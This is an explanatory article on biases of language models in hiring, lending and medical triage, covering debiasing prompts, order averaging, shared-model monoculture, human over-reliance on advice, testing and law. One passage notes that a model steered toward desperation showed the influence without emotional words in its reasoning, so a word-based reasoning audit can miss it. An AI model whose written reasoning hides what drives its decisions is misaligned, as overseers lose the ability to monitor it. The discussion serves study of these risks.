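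In DeFrame, a debiasing method, the model answers a question, rewrites the question with the opposite framing, writes a short guideline for treating both versions fairly, and then revises its answer. Lim and colleagues tested this on BBQ, a set of questions about short scenarios involving different social groups. Across eight models, DeFrame reduced the average bias score by 93% and the difference in bias between the two framings by 92%. Other debiasing prompts also reduced average bias but often left a large difference between framings.

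DeFrame requires four model calls per question, and some steps contribute more than others. For Llama 3.1 8B on questions about disability, asking the model to revise its answer reduced the bias score from 7.0 to 1.5, and the full method reduced it to 0.2. On questions about gender, the full method only narrowed the difference between framings from 3.9 to 2.5.

The BBQ results probably exaggerate how well DeFrame would work in hiring. Lim and colleagues used scenarios that lack the information needed to answer, so the correct answer is always "unknown", and any method that makes a model answer "unknown" more often will score well. An employer, however, has to choose someone. The yes-or-no decisions are closer to that situation, and DeFrame reduced both bias and framing differences in those as well. Most of the tests used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

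### Checking the reasoning for emotion

Lin and colleagues tried to detect emotional influence in a model's written reasoning. They trained a simple classifier on the individual words in reasoning produced under emotion steering. If the classifier flags the model's reasoning, the model has to reflect and answer again; otherwise, the original decision stands.

The audit reduced the average movement caused by emotion vectors in all five models tested, but only by about 4–9% in relative terms. In Qwen3-4B, the movement fell from 23.9% of the range to 22.1%. Turning off step-by-step reasoning would have reduced it more in every model, to 15.8% in Qwen3-4B. But doing so would also lose any improvement reasoning makes to the decisions, whereas the audit requires only a small classifier and an occasional second answer.

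A word-based audit could also easily miss the kind of hidden influence Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude. When they steered the model towards desperation, its reasoning sometimes contained no emotional language.

### Removing details and changing the order

An employer can remove an irrelevant detail, such as a name or an angry paragraph about the last employee, before giving the case to the model. This is easy and keeps that detail from affecting the judgement, but other clues remain, which may be partly why Anzenberg and colleagues still found racial gaps in applications without names.

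In medicine, it's harder to decide what to remove, because a program that stripped the distress from patients' messages could also delete a symptom.

A model has to read candidates in some order, so order effects need a different remedy, which is to score the candidates in both orders and average the results. Suppose applicant A deserves a score of 72 and applicant B deserves 70, but the model adds 5 points to whoever comes second. B wins 75 to 72 when A comes first, and A wins 77 to 70 when B comes first. Averaged over both orders, A scores 74.5 and B scores 72.5, which restores the correct 2-point difference.

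If the model names only a winner and its choice changes when the two applicants are swapped, each applicant gets one vote. The employer then knows that the order decided the result, but not which applicant is better. Comparing two applicants in both orders takes two runs instead of one. Testing every order of four applicants takes 24 runs, though four are enough to put each applicant in each position once.

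Shuffling the order doesn't affect a bias tied to the applicant, such as a preference for certain names. It can also hide a complete failure, as it did with the version of Olmo 3 that chose between urns mostly by position. Users should therefore compare the answers for each order before averaging them.

### Why averaging leaves a shared bias

Averaging over both orders works because the bias helps A in one run and B in the other. Asking the same question again in the same form removes only random error. If a model's scores are too low by b on average and vary randomly around that average with a standard deviation of s, then for n independent runs

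average squared error = b² + s²/n

Suppose an applicant deserves a score of 70, but the model's scores average 6 points too low, with a standard deviation of 8 between runs. The average squared error of a single run is 36 + 64 = 100, so the typical error is 10 points. Averaging 16 runs reduces the random part from 64 to 4, which lowers the typical error to about 6.3 points. More runs cannot bring it below 6, because averaging does not reduce the bias.

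Averaging can make the outcome worse for this applicant. If the pass mark is 68 and the random errors follow a bell curve, the applicant has about a 31% chance of passing by luck on a single run. The average of 16 runs is almost always close to 64, so the chance of passing falls to about 2%.

Majority voting has the same limit. Taking the majority of the three answers in Diyasena and colleagues' exam would have raised accuracy from 94.8% to 95.3% in Instant mode and from 97.2% to 97.9% in Thinking mode, but it requires asking each question three times. On three questions, the majority was wrong in both modes. Many of the models Bini and colleagues tested gave the same type of answer all 100 times they were asked a question, so voting would not have changed the result.

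Reducing a model's randomness can also strengthen a bias. Zuo and colleagues lowered the temperature, which controls how often a model departs from its most likely output. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 3.2 points with neutral patients but lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B's accuracy by 13.3 points with insistent ones. For example, a model that gives the wrong diagnosis suggested by the patient 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time would give the wrong one every time at a temperature of zero.

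Averaging across different models can cancel biases that run in opposite directions. If one model underrates an applicant by 6 points and another overrates the same applicant by 2, their average is only 2 points too low. This might help with racial bias in hiring, where different models favour different groups. It would not remove the tendency to avoid unknown odds, because all four large models that Bini and colleagues tested shared it.

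## What follows for using models in high-stakes decisions?

When many organisations use the same language model, they repeat its errors, so a person wrongly rejected by one employer may be rejected by the others too. Human review is a weak safeguard, because reviewers in experiments often followed bad advice. Organisations therefore need to test a model on their own cases before using it. The law offers limited protection, since most of the relevant rules cover discrimination between groups and barely address anchoring, framing or sensitivity to tone.

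### One applicant and ten employers

Suppose someone applies for ten similar jobs, and each employer interviews a quarter of its applicants. If the employers use separate screeners whose decisions are independent, the chance of getting no interview is

0.75^10 ≈ 5.6%

If all ten employers use one screener that always gives the same answer to the same CV, the applicant has a 75% chance of getting no interviews. The average is 2.5 interviews with or without the shared screener, but with it the applicant always gets either ten interviews or none.

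Suppose one screener rejects every CV with a two-year gap. If only one of the ten employers uses it, an applicant with a gap still has a chance at the other nine, and the risk of getting no interview rises to 7.5%. If all ten use it, the applicant will get no interviews.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of repeated rejection in about 4 million real applications to 156 employers. All the employers used algorithms from the vendor pymetrics, which are not language models and score people on how they play online games. The algorithms advised against 41.8% of applications on average. If these decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would fail all four, but 10% did. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% failed all ten.

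For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed the field experiment at 108 large US companies that Gao and colleagues also cite. The companies did not all use the same vendor. Across 83,000 fictitious applications, the number of applicants rejected everywhere they applied was close to the number expected if each company had decided independently.

Pymetrics reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could count against an applicant in many applications. When the researchers had 495 of the algorithms assess 939 applicants, every applicant still passed at least 52. But an applicant would have had to apply for about 25 jobs to bring the risk of failing them all below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

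### Different models, similar mistakes

Having each employer choose a different model helps less than it seems. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 language models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. They then simulated a market in which each firm picked one model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms' decisions had been independent. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit, but the models' errors, measured against human ratings, were also correlated, and the more accurate models had more similar errors.

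Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, link some of this agreement to post-training. They asked ten open models to choose between two applicants for a job, and varied one applicant's name and graduation year. They counted that applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. This happened in 5.6% of cases with the pretrained models and 17.3% with the post-trained ones. If each model's preference were a coin flip, the figure would be about 1%.

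Bone and colleagues attribute most of the increase to better recognition of qualifications. That is plausible, but their measures of how well an applicant matched the job explained only 16.5% of the variation in the post-trained models' choices, up from 9.3%. The models could also be agreeing on something that has little to do with ability.

Age bias contributed to the problem. After post-training, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for applicants aged about 45 to 58 and 14.5% for those aged about 22 to 35. These rates don't predict how many people would find no work, since each applicant faced the same single rival in all ten models.

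### If someone else gets the job

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that employers sharing a screening algorithm leaves more people out of work. An applicant who receives ten offers can accept only one, so the other nine employers have to move down their lists. With a fixed number of jobs and applicants, the same number of people end up without a job whether or not employers share an algorithm.

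In Kim and colleagues' simulation, sharing a model also had some benefits for applicants. When every firm used the same model, the people who were hired got jobs they liked better, because they had more offers to choose from. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to get a job when firms shared a model, but seven times as likely when firms chose at random. A shared model therefore gave less of an advantage to people with the time to apply widely.

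This answers the claim that shared screening increases unemployment, but it doesn't show that the right people get the jobs. If the model underrates older applicants, employers still fill the same number of vacancies, but older people get fewer of them.

The argument also depends on a fixed number of places. A lender that approves everyone above a certain score doesn't have to replace an applicant it rejects. Hedden and Raghavan accept that with fixed cutoffs, people have a better chance of being approved somewhere when organisations use different algorithms. Medical diagnosis has no fixed number of places either. If two hospitals independently misdiagnose 10% of patients with a certain condition, only 1% of those who visit both will be misdiagnosed twice. If both hospitals rely on the same model, the figure could be as high as 10%.

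### When people learn which tone works

When many organisations use the same language model, the people it evaluates also have the same evaluation to game. Hedden and Raghavan discuss an economic model in which gaming is most worthwhile when there is only one evaluation. A trick may raise one score a lot without changing the others, whereas real improvement raises all of them a little.

If a paragraph about hardship raised scores in a popular screening tool, career advisers would soon recommend including one. Applicants who hadn't heard the advice would lose out, and once everybody followed it, the paragraph would no longer help employers distinguish between applicants. In triage, this could be dangerous, because if non-urgent patients learned to sound panicked, panic would no longer help the model find the urgent cases.

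Hedden and Raghavan suggest averaging several algorithms, which would make it less rewarding to game any one of them, though they are unsure whether this is practical. Averaging would do little against a tone that sways all the models in the same direction.

### Does human review catch the errors?

Many organisations keep a person in charge of the final decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this safeguard with 528 people recruited online. In each task, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified men, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants had to pick more from one group than the other, so the researchers could measure which group they favoured.

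The participants first chose candidates without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations. The recommendations were neutral, moderately biased at rates based on real screening models, or, in the most extreme version, limited to one group. The table shows the researchers' statistical model estimates of how often participants chose more White candidates than others.

| Advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
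|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| Moderately favours other candidates | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| Recommends only White candidates | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Recommends only other candidates | 9.3% | 13.8% |

The widely quoted figure of 90% comes from the most extreme advice. With moderately biased advice, participants favoured each group about as often as the advice did. The recommendations influenced even participants who called them poor. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand seemed to make choices less stereotypical, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

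The four main candidates were about equally good, so following the recommendation was a reasonable way to choose between them. Review can fail for the same reason, because a recruiter who sees two qualified White candidates recommended for one job has no reason to object. The bias shows only across many decisions, and a person who approves them one at a time may never notice it. Most participants were not professional recruiters, who might be more careful or more rushed.

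In experiments, plainly wrong advice has misled even experienced clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

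*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports on a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than with no advice. The paper adds that showing the system's reasons doesn't reliably solve the problem and can increase trust in a wrong answer. A randomised trial cited in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* found the same tendency in physicians advised by a language model.

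One trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign of this. A chatbot assessed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had its assessment from those of doctors who didn't, and found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is reassuring about everyday use. But if the chatbot was usually right, doctors who copied it would have written much the same notes anyway, so the trial is weaker evidence about what happens when it is wrong.

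None of these experiments tested loan officers, and a bank shouldn't assume that its staff would do better. To find out, it could have them judge a sample of applications before and after seeing the model's recommendations, then compare the two sets of decisions.

### Compared with the people they replace

The alternative to a biased model is often a biased person. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) cites a field study in which screening with a simple language model reduced the gap in interview invitations between men and women by almost two-thirds, compared with human recruiters. A model also doesn't get tired, and its errors are easier to study. Bommasani and colleagues could run hundreds of algorithms on the same applicants, which would be impossible with hundreds of recruiters. Once a developer corrects a fault, every user can benefit.

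Human recruiters differ in their biases. Bone and colleagues note that in a field experiment at 108 companies, discrimination against Black applicants varied widely between employers, so an applicant turned away by one had a better chance at another. When employers share a model, applicants can't avoid its faults by applying to another employer that uses it, and a bad update can spread a fault to every user at once.

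Suppose ten employers each have a recruiter who wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants, independently of the others. If the employers instead shared a model that wrongly rejects 8%, they would make fewer errors, but they would all reject the same 8 in every 100 good applicants. Ten independent recruiters would almost never all reject the same good applicant. Real recruiters share some prejudices, so the contrast would be less extreme in practice.

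The value of a small gain in accuracy depends on what a person can do after a wrong decision. The gain may be worth having if they can appeal to someone who judges the case afresh, but it is worth much less if every alternative relies on the same model.

### Simulating people and deciding for them

Some organisations use models to predict what people will do, which requires the models to reproduce human biases. Tak and colleagues point out that human-like emotional bias may be desirable in such a simulation but is a safety concern in a decision system.

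Suppose a bank uses a model to predict how many customers will sell their investments after frightening news. A useful simulation should include customers who panic and sell, customers who hold on, and a few who buy more. A model that always chose the option with the highest expected value would make poor forecasts. But when the same bank asks a model which investments suit a particular customer, an alarming headline unrelated to those investments should not affect the recommendation.

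A model that simulates people should be tested against the range of human answers, including the mistakes, but a model that makes decisions should be tested against the relevant standard, whatever people would have done. The same model could do both jobs with different instructions, but a bank that uses it to simulate frightened customers would have to make sure that none of that persona remains in the prompt when the model gives advice.

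### Testing a model before use

A model's benchmark result is weak evidence of how it will perform in a particular organisation. Roy and colleagues argue that readiness is a property of the whole configured system, including its screening rules, prompts, answer format and permissions. An employer that switches from scoring candidates to comparing them head-to-head has a new system to test, even if the model stays the same.

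An organisation should test the model on realistic cases from its own work, including many borderline ones, since irrelevant details can most easily change the model's decision in these. Experts should first agree on the right answers. Testers can then run counterfactual audits, in which they change the order, names, wording or tone but keep the relevant facts the same, and check whether the decision changes.

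Changing only one thing between versions of a résumé takes care. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) did this well when it tested whether screening models favour applicants who express trust in AI. The researchers started with 2,484 real résumés and kept 566 that had a suitable self-introduction and no mention of AI. They rewrote only the introduction and kept its tone professional in every version. In the sceptical versions, they wrote about verification and human oversight instead of attacking the technology, so that a hostile tone couldn't explain the result.

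To test whether tone affects a model's triage ratings, a hospital might run 400 past records through the model twice, once with a nurse's complaint about a long shift added and once with a neutral sentence of the same length. Suppose the neutral sentence makes eight ratings more urgent and eight less urgent, while the complaint makes 18 more urgent and six less urgent. The neutral result suggests that about 4% of ratings change for no good reason. The complaint also shifts ratings towards urgency, by a net 12 patients, or 3%.

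The hospital should give the same records to its nurses to compare their bias with the model's. Different nurses should see each version so that nobody notices the change. If the complaint changes the nurses' ratings by 6%, the model may be an improvement despite its bias.

The hospital should set its limits before it sees the results. It should also repeat the test after every update to the model or the prompt, and keep the test cases private so they don't end up in training data.

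Passing a test shows that the tested changes had little effect on those kinds of cases in that version of the system, but it can't rule out rare failures. If the result changes in none of 300 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (the usual 95% upper limit is 3 divided by the number of cases). In a hospital with 100,000 patients a year, that would be up to about 1,000 people.

A model can also pass a test and still have problems the test wasn't designed to find. Kitahara and Yamaguchi propose an audit for job postings that checks their vocabulary, runs the model with candidates of different backgrounds, and flags any group whose selection rate is less than four-fifths of the majority group's. This would catch a consistent disadvantage, but not the instability Nghiem and colleagues found, where a change of name helps one applicant and harms another while the group averages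 stay equal. And an employer cannot tell from its own test whether other employers are rejecting the same people.

### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach of the main laws. It classes recruitment, credit scoring of individuals and emergency triage as high-risk uses, and also covers AI in many medical devices. Providers of these systems must meet requirements for risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness and human oversight. A triage system that changed its ratings because a nurse was in a bad mood could fall short on accuracy or robustness, even if it treated every group alike. The Act also requires human overseers to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. But it sets no specific test for anchoring, framing or tone.

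Bommasani and colleagues give 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the duties on hiring systems. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for uses such as hiring and credit to December 2027 at the latest, so organisations need to check the current timetable.

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit and publish a summary. The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. It doesn't test for order effects or sensitivity to tone, and it doesn't cover age, so a model with the age bias that Bone and colleagues found could pass. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that the law has had limited effect, partly because employers have discretion over whether it applies to them.

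Even for race, the result depends on how auditors group the data. Across all pymetrics applications, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold that US regulators use. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, 10.6% of positions fell below the threshold for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. The city's guidance doesn't address this difference. Federal policy is also unsettled, since a 2025 executive order put the practice of judging discrimination by unequal results under scrutiny.

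Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans and healthcare, among others. It targeted unlawful treatment of protected groups, so a model swayed equally by everyone's tone would not have breached it. In 2025 legislators postponed the start to 30 June 2026 while they debated changes, and the duties in force may now differ from the original text.

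In US healthcare, oversight of software depends mainly on whether it counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that supports health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly. If software counts as a device, the FDA can consider any error that affects safety, including one caused by a patient's tone. The FDA doesn't review exempt software this way, so professionals are relied on to catch its mistakes, which the radiologists in the mammogram experiment often failed to do.

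None of these laws provides a direct measure of whether the same people are rejected by many organisations. Bone and colleagues propose that regulators run a standard audit at many firms and compare the results. A regulator could send the same set of test applications to every large employer in a city and count how many are rejected by all of them, which no single employer can do.
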